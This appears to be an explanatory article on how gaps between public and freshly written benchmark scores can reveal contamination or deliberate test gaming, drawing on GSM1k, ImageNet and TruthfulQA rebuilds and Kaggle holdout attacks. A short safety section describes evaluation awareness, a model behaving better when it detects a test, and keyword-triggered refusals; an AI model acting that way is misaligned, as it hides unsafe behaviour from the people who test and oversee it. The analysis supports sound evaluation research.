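# Gaps between public and freshly written held-out test scores as evidence of test gaming

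## What a gap between public and fresh test scores is

AI developers use benchmarks to report what their models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Most benchmarks are public, so a model may score well partly because the questions were in its training data. Researchers check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

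Suppose a model gets 95% on a published arithmetic test and 85% on a new, similar test. The developer may have deliberately trained the model on the published questions, or may have collected web pages as training text without noticing that some contained copies of the test. The new questions may also be harder, or the new test may be so short that the drop is due to chance.

A *public test set* consists of questions that anyone can read, and so can train on. A *held-out test set* consists of questions that the test's makers keep from the developer of the tested model. Ideally, the makers split one collection at random and publish only one part, so that the two parts differ only by chance. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, point out that most benchmarks have no held-out part, because their makers usually released everything. Checking such a benchmark requires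 a *fresh parallel test set*, which consists of new questions written to match the public ones in style, topic and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for school arithmetic. A fresh set gives a weaker guarantee of a match than a random split does, because the match depends on how well the writers imitated the original. The *gap* is the model's score on the public test minus its score on the held-out or fresh one, in percentage points. In the example it is 10.

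### Contamination, practice and gaming

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, whether by accident or design. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by working through the questions and the other with the answer key. AI models present a further problem, because testers usually cannot check what a model was trained on.

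Occasionally a model's output shows that it has memorized a public test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, was given some solved problems from a public programming test called HumanEval and one more to solve. The model solved it, then wrote out the next four problems of the test in their original order, with the official solutions and even the misspelling "examble" in one of them. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong across 20 benchmarks, the model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models. The model might have solved some of those questions without having memorized them, so the 16.6-point drop is better read as an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed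 than as an estimate of it.

*Targeted training* is training aimed at the kind of question a known test asks. A developer can do this without the questions themselves, by generating thousands of similar ones or drilling the model on the answer format. The same researchers looked for its effects by comparing scores on 89 public coding tasks with scores on versions whose requirements or starting code an earlier team had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers suspect that the models were overfitted to the familiar tasks. This is plausible, but altering a task can also make it harder. The comparison included no *reference model*, meaning a model thought not to have trained on the originals, whose drop would indicate how much harder the altered tasks were.

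Education researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did. They use the term *score inflation* for the part of a score that does not carry over to new questions measuring the same thing. Daniel Koretz, who teaches educational measurement at Harvard, said in a 2008 interview with the blogger Eduwonkette, *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, that "improving performance on the familiar but not the unfamiliar is score inflation." A test samples a small part of a subject, much as a poll samples a few voters, and the sample stops representing the whole once people work on the sample itself. They can do this only if they can predict the test, which they usually can.

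Inflation in this sense requires no bad faith, whereas *test gaming* means deliberately raising a test score without improving what the test measures to the same degree. The border between gaming and ordinary preparation is blurry. Leaving cheating aside, *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes two things that teachers do. Reallocation moves lesson time towards the topics that the test covers. Coaching drills details of the test that have no importance in themselves. For example, questions on Pythagoras' theorem in the Massachusetts state exam generally have whole-number answers, so one preparation book advises students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A student who follows that advice gets the marks but is stuck when a triangle has sides of 4 and 7. Reallocation teaches real mathematics, but it still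 inflates the total if the neglected topics matter to the people who use the score.

Both have close parallels in AI development. A developer who buys more mathematical training text because customers look at mathematics scores is reallocating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can become overfitted to a benchmark without being trained on its questions, if its developers collect training data that resembles the benchmark or use benchmark scores to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Whether keeping the highest-scoring version is gaming depends on what the developer knows and intends. It is hardly gaming if the developer honestly believes that version is the best, but it would be if the developer had seen another version do better on fresh questions.

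Some studies use "gaming" more broadly than usual. Haimes and colleagues, for example, use "evaluation gaming" for any process that leads to a systematic gap between benchmark performance and practical usefulness. They found gaps of up to 16 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and concluded that developers will game evaluations without proper oversight. The gaps count as gaming under their definition, but the conclusion does not follow in the ordinary sense of the word, because they measured nothing that shows what developers intended.

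### Four parts of one number

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, worked out what goes into a gap when they rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests. Imagine the whole pool of questions from which the public test came, and the pool from which the new test came. Write A(public) and A(new) for the model's accuracy on the two tests, and A(pool) and A(new pool) for the accuracy it would have on everything in each pool. Then, turning their formula from error rates into accuracies,

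A(public) − A(new) = [A(public) − A(pool)] + [A(pool) − A(new pool)] + [A(new pool) − A(new)].

The equation always holds because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because each bracket has a different cause. A(public) − A(pool) is what Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap, which is how much better the model does on the published questions than on others like them. A(pool) − A(new pool) comes from a difference between the two kinds of question. A(new pool) − A(new) comes from chance in which questions were drawn for the new test.

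Luck also affects the public test, where it hides inside the adaptivity gap. And adaptation can be an accident or somebody's plan. For the question of gaming it is therefore more convenient to collect all the luck in one term and divide the adaptation by intent:

gap = difficulty mismatch + sampling noise + accidental inflation + deliberate inflation.

*Difficulty mismatch* is the part of the gap that arises because the new questions are harder than the old ones. It can be large even when the new questions only reword the old ones. *CleanScore* (2026) reanalysed many models' answers to public tests and to paraphrases of them. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, paraphrasing alone produced a gap of about 0.21, or 21 points, in uncontaminated models. Without that control, anyone who saw the gap would probably have suspected the developers of gaming the test.

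Sampling noise shrinks as tests grow. If both tests in the opening example had 100 questions, the usual 95% margin on the 10-point gap would be about 8 points either way. With 1,000 questions each, it would be under 3. Recht and colleagues used 10,000 new images for one of their tests, which was enough to estimate each model's accuracy to within about a point and rule out luck as the explanation for the drops they saw.

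Parts of the gap can also be negative. If the new questions are easier than the old ones, the difficulty mismatch shrinks the gap and hides some of the inflation. The models below are invented, and each scores 95% on the public test and 85% on the fresh one.

| Model | Difficulty mismatch | Sampling noise | Accidental inflation | Deliberate inflation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
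| B | 2 | −1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 10 |

Model A's developer did nothing wrong, B's was careless, and C's cheated on a test whose replacement was slightly too easy. The two scores show only the combined effect of the developer's conduct and any difference in difficulty between the tests. Recht and colleagues note that, with a single model, it is unclear how to separate the terms in their own formula for adaptation to the old test and for a difference between the tests. They needed many models to make progress on this. The general remedy is to subtract the gap that reference models show and study the remainder, the *excess gap*. But even a perfect subtraction would leave models B and C looking much alike. The evidence that distinguishes them is in training records, purchase orders and messages between staff, which extra test questions can't provide.

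A small gap does not rule out test gaming. Angulo and colleagues argue that holding out a test set prevents only one cause of undeserved scores, the questions themselves getting into the training data. A private medical test may draw on published case reports that the model has read. New questions may also follow a template that the model has practised so often that it skips the reasoning the test is supposed to measure. It then does equally well on old and new questions, so there is no gap. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of questions from the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, in which new items were easier for examinees when they shared both content and style with familiar items than when they shared only the mathematics. Writing new questions in a style closer to the old ones reduces the difficulty mismatch, but it also lets any coaching raise scores on the new test more.

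### Why safety scores are different

A *safety benchmark* tests whether a model behaves safely, often by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They point out that an ability test measures how well a model performs, while a safety test judges its potential for harm, so a more capable model may be less safe. For example, GPT-5 could help with a weapon design that GPT-2 could not have produced. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks their makers defined in advance, for instance with a fixed list of prompts. A developer who has the list knows quite precisely which requests the model will face.

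It is also easier to teach a model to pass such a list than to pass a mathematics test. Each arithmetic problem has its own answer, so memorising one doesn't help with the next, whereas on many safety tests the right response to nearly every question is the same refusal. The model only has to learn when to refuse, and it may learn this from superficial cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) built five variants of a training set from the same 256 harmful requests. In each variant, a refusal statement was attached only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained one chosen keyword, and the other answers gave only a rationale. The paper then tested the resulting models on 250 harmless questions that sounded harmful, 50 for each keyword. Each model became less willing to answer questions containing its own keyword, and its behaviour on the others barely changed.

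This shows only that a word can trigger needless refusals, not that a dangerous request gets through when the word is missing. But if refusal can depend on a keyword, a model could refuse everything on a published list and comply when someone words the same request differently. A fresh parallel test is the natural way to find out. The two tests may still differ in difficulty, though. For a safety test, "harder" may mean that the new requests are better disguised, or that reasonable people would disagree about whether the model should refuse them.

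Another hazard is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better whenever it notices a test, it will also behave better on fresh questions that look like a test, so the gap may be close to zero even when the safety score is badly wrong.

Buyers will discover when a model is less useful than its inflated ability score suggested, but people who rely on an inflated safety score may not learn that the model is less safe than it looked until there is an accident.

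### From a gap to an accusation

Suppose two states agree to hold their AI models to a safety standard and to exchange test results. One state tests a model from the other on fresh questions and gets a score of 85%, as in the opening example, instead of the reported 95%. To conclude that the other state gamed its results, the first state has to make three inferences, each of which depends on the one before.

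To conclude from a gap that a developer gamed a test, one must first infer that the public score is inflated, which means ruling out harder fresh questions and bad luck. Better tests and more reference models can settle much of this statistical question. One must then infer that the inflation was deliberate. ERNIE recited a test in order, including a spelling mistake, which is stronger evidence of contamination than any difference between two scores. But the recitation doesn't show who put the test into the training data or whether anyone knew it was there.

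The final inference needed is that a government is responsible for the gaming. The developer will often be a company, and its government may have ordered the gaming, known of it and kept quiet, or passed on the company's figures in good faith. In the last case, the company deceived its own government too. How much this counts against the state depends on what it had promised. A state that promised only to report honestly has a better defence than one that promised to verify the figures.

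Doubts at each step compound, so an accusing state that is 90% sure the gap is inflation, 60% sure the inflation, if real, was deliberate, and 40% sure the government is responsible for it, if deliberate, should be about 22% sure of the whole accusation.

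## Studies that rebuilt a test from scratch

To show that a public score is inflated, researchers have to know how hard the new questions are compared with the old ones. Three teams rebuilt all or part of a well-known test as faithfully as they could, then checked their copy against the original. Recht and colleagues rebuilt two image-recognition tests in 2019. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a test of school arithmetic, and Haimes and colleagues rebuilt part of a test about common misconceptions. All three teams found gaps but explained them differently.

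### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both test whether a model can name what a picture shows. By 2019 researchers had competed on them for almost ten years, often testing a model, changing a setting and testing again on the same images. Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether this reuse had produced models that fitted those images better than they recognised objects in general. They thought researchers had probably done more of this tuning on CIFAR-10, because it is small enough for many groups to work on, whereas ImageNet needs far more computing power.

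"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that the original makers had documented. For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the originals came from, and two graduate students on the team took the role of the students who had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same years, then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them the original instructions. The new sets had only 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The researchers kept them small partly because the original makers might already have taken the easy images, which would have left harder ones for a large new set.

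All the models did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. ImageNet researchers also use top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses. On that measure, the best model lost 6 points, about as much as the field had gained in the previous five years.

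This looks like what a decade of overfitting would produce, but the pattern across models points the other way. The rankings hardly changed, and a straight line predicts a model's new accuracy from its old one quite well. In percentages, the lines are

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

On the line fitted to CIFAR-10 models' old and new test scores, a model with 85% on the old images gets about 71% on the new ones, and a model with 95% gets about 88%, so the better model loses about half as many points. Better models were generally later ones, developed after more rounds of tuning on the test. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most.

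The argument that later models lost less depends somewhat on measuring the loss in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of a much older method that uses random features less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. By that measure, the newer model lost more. Converting accuracies to positions on a normal curve, a common way to compare scores near 100%, shows that both models fell by about 0.45 standard deviations. It is therefore safer to conclude only that later models did not lose more, not that they lost less.

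The old methods also serve, in effect, as reference models. Recht and colleagues wrote their own code for the random-features model and for Fisher vectors, an old ImageNet method whose accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. Neither program had gone through years of competition on the test, yet both lost 11 points or more.

The stable ranking is weaker evidence against test gaming than it may seem, because a ranking can stay the same even when the scores in it are inflated. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public language models on original and paraphrased questions and found that contamination mostly raises absolute scores and rarely changes the order of the models.

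Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool. This doesn't explain how the new images could be harder when the team had copied the whole procedure.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains most of the gap. Recht's team had tried to match the clarity of the old and new photos, using the share of Mechanical Turk workers who agreed that a photo showed the named object. With only about ten workers per photo, that share is a noisy estimate, and the errors do not cancel out.

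A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 90% of workers would accept a clear photo and 50% would accept a murky one. Suppose also that nine in ten ImageNet photos are clear, because its makers had already filtered them, but only half of the new Flickr candidates are. A photo that seven out of ten workers accepted is then 82% likely to be a clear photo that happened to score low if it comes from ImageNet, but only 33% likely to be clear if it comes from the new candidates. Matching the two sets on workers' acceptance rates will therefore make the new set murkier, even though the matched rates make the sets look equally clear.

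After correcting for the mismatch in difficulty between the two tests, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an average 11.7-point drop on ImageNet remained unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from adaptation to the test or from unmeasured differences between the images. Most of the models' apparent failure came from the mismatch. The team that rebuilt the test had introduced it through the matching step meant to prevent it. The same can happen in any rebuilt test whose makers match on a noisy measure and draw from a different pool.

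### School arithmetic: GSM1k

GSM8k is a collection of about 8,500 math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By April 2024 the best models were scoring over 95% on it. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, commissioned a matching test called GSM1k. They spent about $180,000 in all, paying people in the United States $20 to $25 an hour to write the problems. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps to solve and had to write a new one that took the same number. The team did not allow writers to use chatbots or paraphrase existing problems. One new problem asks at what price Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make a $24 profit.

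Trusted reviewers then checked the problems for correctness, level and format, and a separate group solved each one without seeing the answer. The team discarded every problem where the two answers differed, cutting the number from 2,108 to 1,419. A quality audit removed another 44. Because models do worse with large numbers and the new test's answers were slightly larger than the old test's, the team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched. The paper gives the final count as 1,250 in its main text and 1,205 in its data sheet.

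Braun (2026) states in *Excess Separability* that someone who reads only the text of a question should do no better than chance at telling whether it came from the original test or the rebuilt one. Zhang's team tested something close to this. They showed 19 people, none of whom had written problems, groups of four GSM8k questions and one GSM1k question, and rewarded them for identifying the GSM1k question. The participants succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine.

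New problems can look like the old ones and still be harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared their difficulty by asking 14 people to solve as many as they could in 15 minutes. On average, people solved 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, and the team concluded that the new test was comparable and perhaps slightly easier. With so few people, the result is also compatible with the new problems taking about a tenth longer. The check also measured people's speed, which may not track how often a language model makes a mistake.

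The team also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8k, and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. These are reference models in the strict sense, so this is the right kind of check, but they were too weak for it. The largest GPT-2 solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones, and a model that fails nearly every problem will score about the same on an easy test as on a hard one.

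Zhang and colleagues then tested more than 60 models. Most scored higher on the old questions than on the new ones, by up to 8 percentage points. The table below shows a selection, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the gap when the team used a prompt with sample problems from outside GSM8k and a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with the other prompt |
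|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

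With tests of this size, chance can move a gap by about 4 points either way for a model that gets half the questions right, and by about 2 points for one that gets 90%. Many of the gaps for individual models are within that range, so Zhang and colleagues give more weight to patterns across models from the same developer. All six of Microsoft's Phi models did worse on the new questions, as did every model from the French company Mistral except Mistral Large. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models showed little or no gap. Chance is a poor explanation for gaps in the same direction across a whole family. The test itself is also a poor explanation for the difference between families, since all of them answered the same questions.

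The last column of the table, however, shows that a model's gap can depend on the prompt, so a tester who used only one prompt could have suspected the wrong models. Phi-3-medium's gap disappears with the other prompt, and DeepSeek-Math's goes from negative to 6.4 points. The first prompt probably worked so badly for DeepSeek-Math that its score was meaningless, since its GSM8k accuracy rises from 18.7% to 76.0% with the other one. Math-Shepherd and Yi-6B-Chat have large gaps with both prompts.

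The paper's largest reported drop also shrank between versions, from 13 points in spring 2024 to 8 in the later one. The gap for Xwin-Math-13B went from 10.2 points to 6.4, and the gap for Yi-34B-Chat from 7.2 to 3.5. Because estimates for the same models changed by almost 4 points between versions, a gap of 3 or 4 points in a single study is weak evidence of test gaming.

### Had the models memorized GSM8k?

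To investigate the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test questions. For each question, they summed the log probabilities of its tokens and divided by the number of characters. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it saw in training. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k questions tended to have larger gaps.

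The later version of the paper is inconsistent about the strength of the link, giving 0.36 as the rank correlation in one place and as its square in another. The two rankings share about 13% of their variation if 0.36 is the correlation, and 36% if it is the square. The paper's p-value of 0.03 fits a correlation of 0.36 across some 35 models, so the weaker link is probably the right one.

Some models were exceptions to the average pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave the test questions the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave them the highest, yet the two had similar gaps. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its makers had used synthetic data to train a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about how to reason through GSM8k problems without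 the problems themselves. If so, a score can be inflated without any test questions in the training data. The Llemma models gave the questions a very high probability but had almost no gap. Their makers published the training data and reported a very small number of GSM8k examples in it, so a little contamination need not inflate a score.

Mistral Large had no gap, while the smaller Mistral models had gaps of roughly 1 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept GSM8k out of the training data of its largest model only. They thought it more likely that Mistral Large had also been trained on the problems, but was good enough at arithmetic to solve new ones anyway.

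Some simple algebra shows how this could work. Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of new problems, and has memorized the answers to a share *m* of the public ones, spread evenly over easy and hard problems. It will get *s* + *m*(1 − *s*) of the public test right, so

gap = *m*(1 − *s*)

If a model has memorized 20% of the test, the gap is 10 points when it can solve half of the new problems but only 2 points when it can solve 90% of them. A test of 1,200 questions can barely detect a 2-point gap.

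The finding that Mistral Large had no gap is a little shaky. The main results come from a program that takes the last number in each answer, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the model then adds a remark containing another number. For 11 models, the team had people read the answers instead. Mistral Large then got 89.2% on the old test and 87.5% on the new one, a gap of 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. By the formula, this gap and Mistral Medium's 3.5-point gap both imply that the model had memorized about 14% of the test. Neither gap is precise enough to support a firm conclusion, but the figures are compatible with the two models having seen the same things in training.

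A small gap in a strong model is therefore poor evidence that its developer kept the test out of the training data. It does suggest that the public score is roughly accurate, which may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model can do arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k under the MIT licence when three open models of different lineages scored 95% on it, or at the end of 2025, whichever came first. Until then they planned to keep nearly all of it private, although testing closed models meant sending the questions to the companies that made them. They assumed those companies would not train on the questions, and held back a few extra ones in case they did. Scale AI's *Math*, the company's own leaderboard for GSM1k, stopped in January 2025 with only 50 questions public. The data seems to have been released since. Scale AI's *gsm1k*, a dataset on Hugging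 Face, has at least 1,000 rows of questions and answers, but its licence field is empty, and in August 2026 Braun described GSM1k as "not redistributable at all". Any developer who can download the data can train on it, so a high GSM1k score from a recent model is weaker evidence of ability than it was in 2024.

### Common misconceptions: Retro-Misconceptions

Arithmetic tests are relatively easy to rebuild because new problems are easy to invent. Haimes and colleagues tried a harder case, the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. One question of this kind asks how to get rid of a skunk's smell, and a tempting wrong answer is to bathe in tomato juice.

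TruthfulQA was written in two stages. Questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly were thrown out of the first set, and more questions were then modelled on those that remained. That version of GPT-3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering. Haimes and colleagues therefore rebuilt only the questions written after the filtering, and only those in the category of misconceptions. They used no language models for the writing. They advise anyone who follows their method to model each new question on a randomly chosen old one and to copy even its mistakes. They also note that TruthfulQA is biased towards the United States and that the stock answer "I have no comment" is almost always right when it appears.

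They accepted the new set, Retro-Misconceptions, only after it passed four tests. Each test starts from the assumption that the old and new questions come from the same source, and a set fails if the evidence against that assumption is significant at the 5% level.

| Check | Result | Expected if the sets are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for three models older than TruthfulQA | −1.3 ± 2.8, −1.2 ± 7.4 and −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
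| A trained classifier tells old questions from new | 53.7% right | 50% |
| Average similarity of meaning within each set, compared with random reshuffles | p = 0.067 and p = 0.935 | p above 0.05 |
| People pick the one new question out of three | 31.3% right | 33.3% |

The similarity test used a program to convert each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The team then measured how alike the questions in each set were, and calculated how often a random division of the pooled questions would give a result as extreme. In the test with people, 23 participants first studied ten labelled questions from each set, so they had a better chance of spotting differences than the GSM1k participants did.

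When Haimes and colleagues applied the classifier and the similarity test to the 50 public GSM1k questions, GSM1k failed both. The classifier distinguished them from GSM8k questions to a small but significant extent. This doesn't show that GSM1k is harder, since the classifier may rely on wording that doesn't affect the arithmetic. But it evidently detected differences that people missed when asked to pick the odd one out.

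A set passes each of the four tests when the team finds no significant difference, but a small or noisy comparison will usually find none. Two of the three older models had error margins of 7 or 8 points, so a new set that was 5 points harder could have passed with them. Haimes and colleagues also expect a set to need many rounds of revision before it passes. Revision does make the sets more alike, but if a team keeps adjusting questions until the set passes, the final p-value is no longer an independent check. Tuning a model on a public benchmark causes the same problem.

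The two sets of questions may also differ in subject matter. Recht's team feared that the original makers had used up the easy images, and something similar may happen with misconceptions. The first team would probably have started with the famous ones, which may leave a second team with more obscure ones. A weak old model might do badly on both sets and show no gap, while a newer model that has read many articles debunking the famous misconceptions would do better on the old set, without having seen the test. Haimes and colleagues recognised the general problem, and compared it to a primary-school pupil who scores about the same on two mathematics exams even though one includes university questions. They tried to address it by giving the old models help such as sample questions and several guesses, but this can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

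"Benchmark Inflation" (Haimes et al., 2024) tested 20 models on existing TruthfulQA questions and on newly written ones, and found that some scored up to 16 points higher on the old questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The new questions may be harder, which could explain part of these gaps. But older models' scores on the two sets were close, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain all of them.

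GPT-4 did slightly better on the new arithmetic questions than on the public ones. The formula for Mistral Large suggests a reason for the contrast. A capable model can solve an arithmetic problem it has never seen, so memorizing the public ones helps it little, but it can't work out whether tomato juice removes the smell of skunk unless it has read about it. On a test of facts, memorizing the public questions may therefore keep raising a model's score long after it has become good at reasoning.

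### From exposure to gaming

Haimes and colleagues reason that if the two sets come from the same source and the gap exceeds sampling error, the model must have had direct or indirect exposure to the public questions. That follows if the premise is true, but their claim about gaming needs more evidence because exposure can be accidental. TruthfulQA had been online for years, so its questions could have reached a model through copies on the web, articles that discuss them or data that the developer bought.

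The breadth of the finding somewhat weakens the case for deliberate training. The study found inflated scores in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Google and Microsoft. All five companies may have decided to train on TruthfulQA, but the same pattern would appear if the public test had ended up in everybody's web data. Deliberate training would be the better explanation if there were evidence that a shared cause can't produce, such as one developer's models showing clearly more inflation than others trained on similar data.

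Zhang and colleagues make a milder version of the same argument. They tested some little-known models because these sat near the top of a public leaderboard, found that many did much worse on GSM1k, and took this as a sign that the models' makers were mainly gaming GSM8k. They may well be right, but models picked for high public scores will include some that were merely lucky, and those tend to score lower on any new test. With more than 1,000 questions, luck accounts for only a point or two, so it could explain some of the smaller drops but not a drop of 7 points.

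### Later tests on newer models

Repeating the GSM1k study on today's models would provide little evidence about test gaming. By late 2024, Scale AI's leaderboard listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.6% on GSM1k and four other models above 95%. A model that solves 96% of the new problems can have a gap of at most 4 points, even if it has memorized the entire old test. A useful replication would need a harder test and a new, closely matched version of it, which is expensive to write.

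The closest later studies have altered existing questions instead of writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so that they referred to their subject only indirectly. The scores of six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. But a question that hides its subject is harder for anyone, because they must first work out what it is about. The 100 questions were also spread over six subjects, with fewer than 20 for each, so the figures for law and ethics come from very small samples.

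In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured larger drops, of 13.3 and 15.8 points, for recent models on altered coding tasks. It used only 89 tasks, so the margin of error on each drop could be as much as 12 or 13 points, though it is probably smaller because the original and altered versions of a task have much in common.

A different experiment in the same paper strengthens the case against one of the two models, Kimi-K3.1-Pro. It used Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer and hidden programs check the result. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no limits on how high or low the voices may go. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden programs check. A single case could be an educated guess, since harmony textbooks give the usual ranges of choir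 voices. But an automatic judge found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks when Kimi-K3.1-Pro was working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

Current models still show large drops, but it is uncertain how much of this comes from inflated public scores, because none of these newer comparisons used a matched set of new questions.

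## Private leaderboards, hidden questions and questions dated after training

Anyone who rebuilds a public test has to imitate its original writers, and the new questions may be harder or easier than the originals. Test makers who plan ahead can avoid this imitation. They can write one set of questions, publish part of it and hide the rest. An outside organisation can keep its own questions private, run the models on them and publish only the scores. Test makers can also keep adding questions and test each model on those written after its training data ends.

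### How a hidden set leaks

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has used hidden splits for years. Contestants get labelled training examples and a test set whose labels they have to predict. Kaggle randomly divides the test set into a public and a private part, without telling contestants which examples are in which. Teams submit predictions for the whole set, but the leaderboard shows only their scores on the public part. Kaggle releases the private scores at the end and uses them to decide the winner. Because the split is random, the two parts are equally difficult on average.

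The public part is still vulnerable, because every score reveals a little about the missing labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. Suppose the public part has 4,000 examples, each labelled 0 or 1. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses and discards every list that scores below 50%. The lists that remain were lucky, and on average they beat 50% by about 0.6 points. The attacker then takes a majority vote of these lists on each example, which adds up their small leanings towards the right labels. With *k* submissions and *n* public labels, a normal approximation gives

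public score ≈ 50 + 23 × √(*k*/*n*)

as long as *k* is well below *n*. That is about 54% after 100 submissions and 61% after 1,000. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 others, and the score on the others stayed near 50%.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake by accident. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst picked variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the held-out set both to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

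Both teams proposed ways to limit how much people can learn about a hidden set from its scores. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Random guesses rarely succeed, and each success raises the score to beat. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can make an ordinary leaderboard's error ten times larger, but it raises the Ladder's worst-case error by only about a quarter. The method of Dwork and colleagues compares a result on the training half with the same result on the held-out half. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training figure. Otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out figure with random noise added.

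Neither method allows unlimited use of a small hidden set. A companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives the second method a fixed budget, and the method stops answering when the budget runs out. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

An AI developer that can query a hidden test repeatedly and uses the scores to choose which model version to release is in much the same position as a Kaggle team. Its scores may drift upwards even if the questions stay secret.

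### What happened in 120 competitions

In practice the gap between public and private scores seems to be small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 points and was negative as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, and each had an obvious defect. One had a split that was not really random, one drew its test set from only seven people, and three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples.

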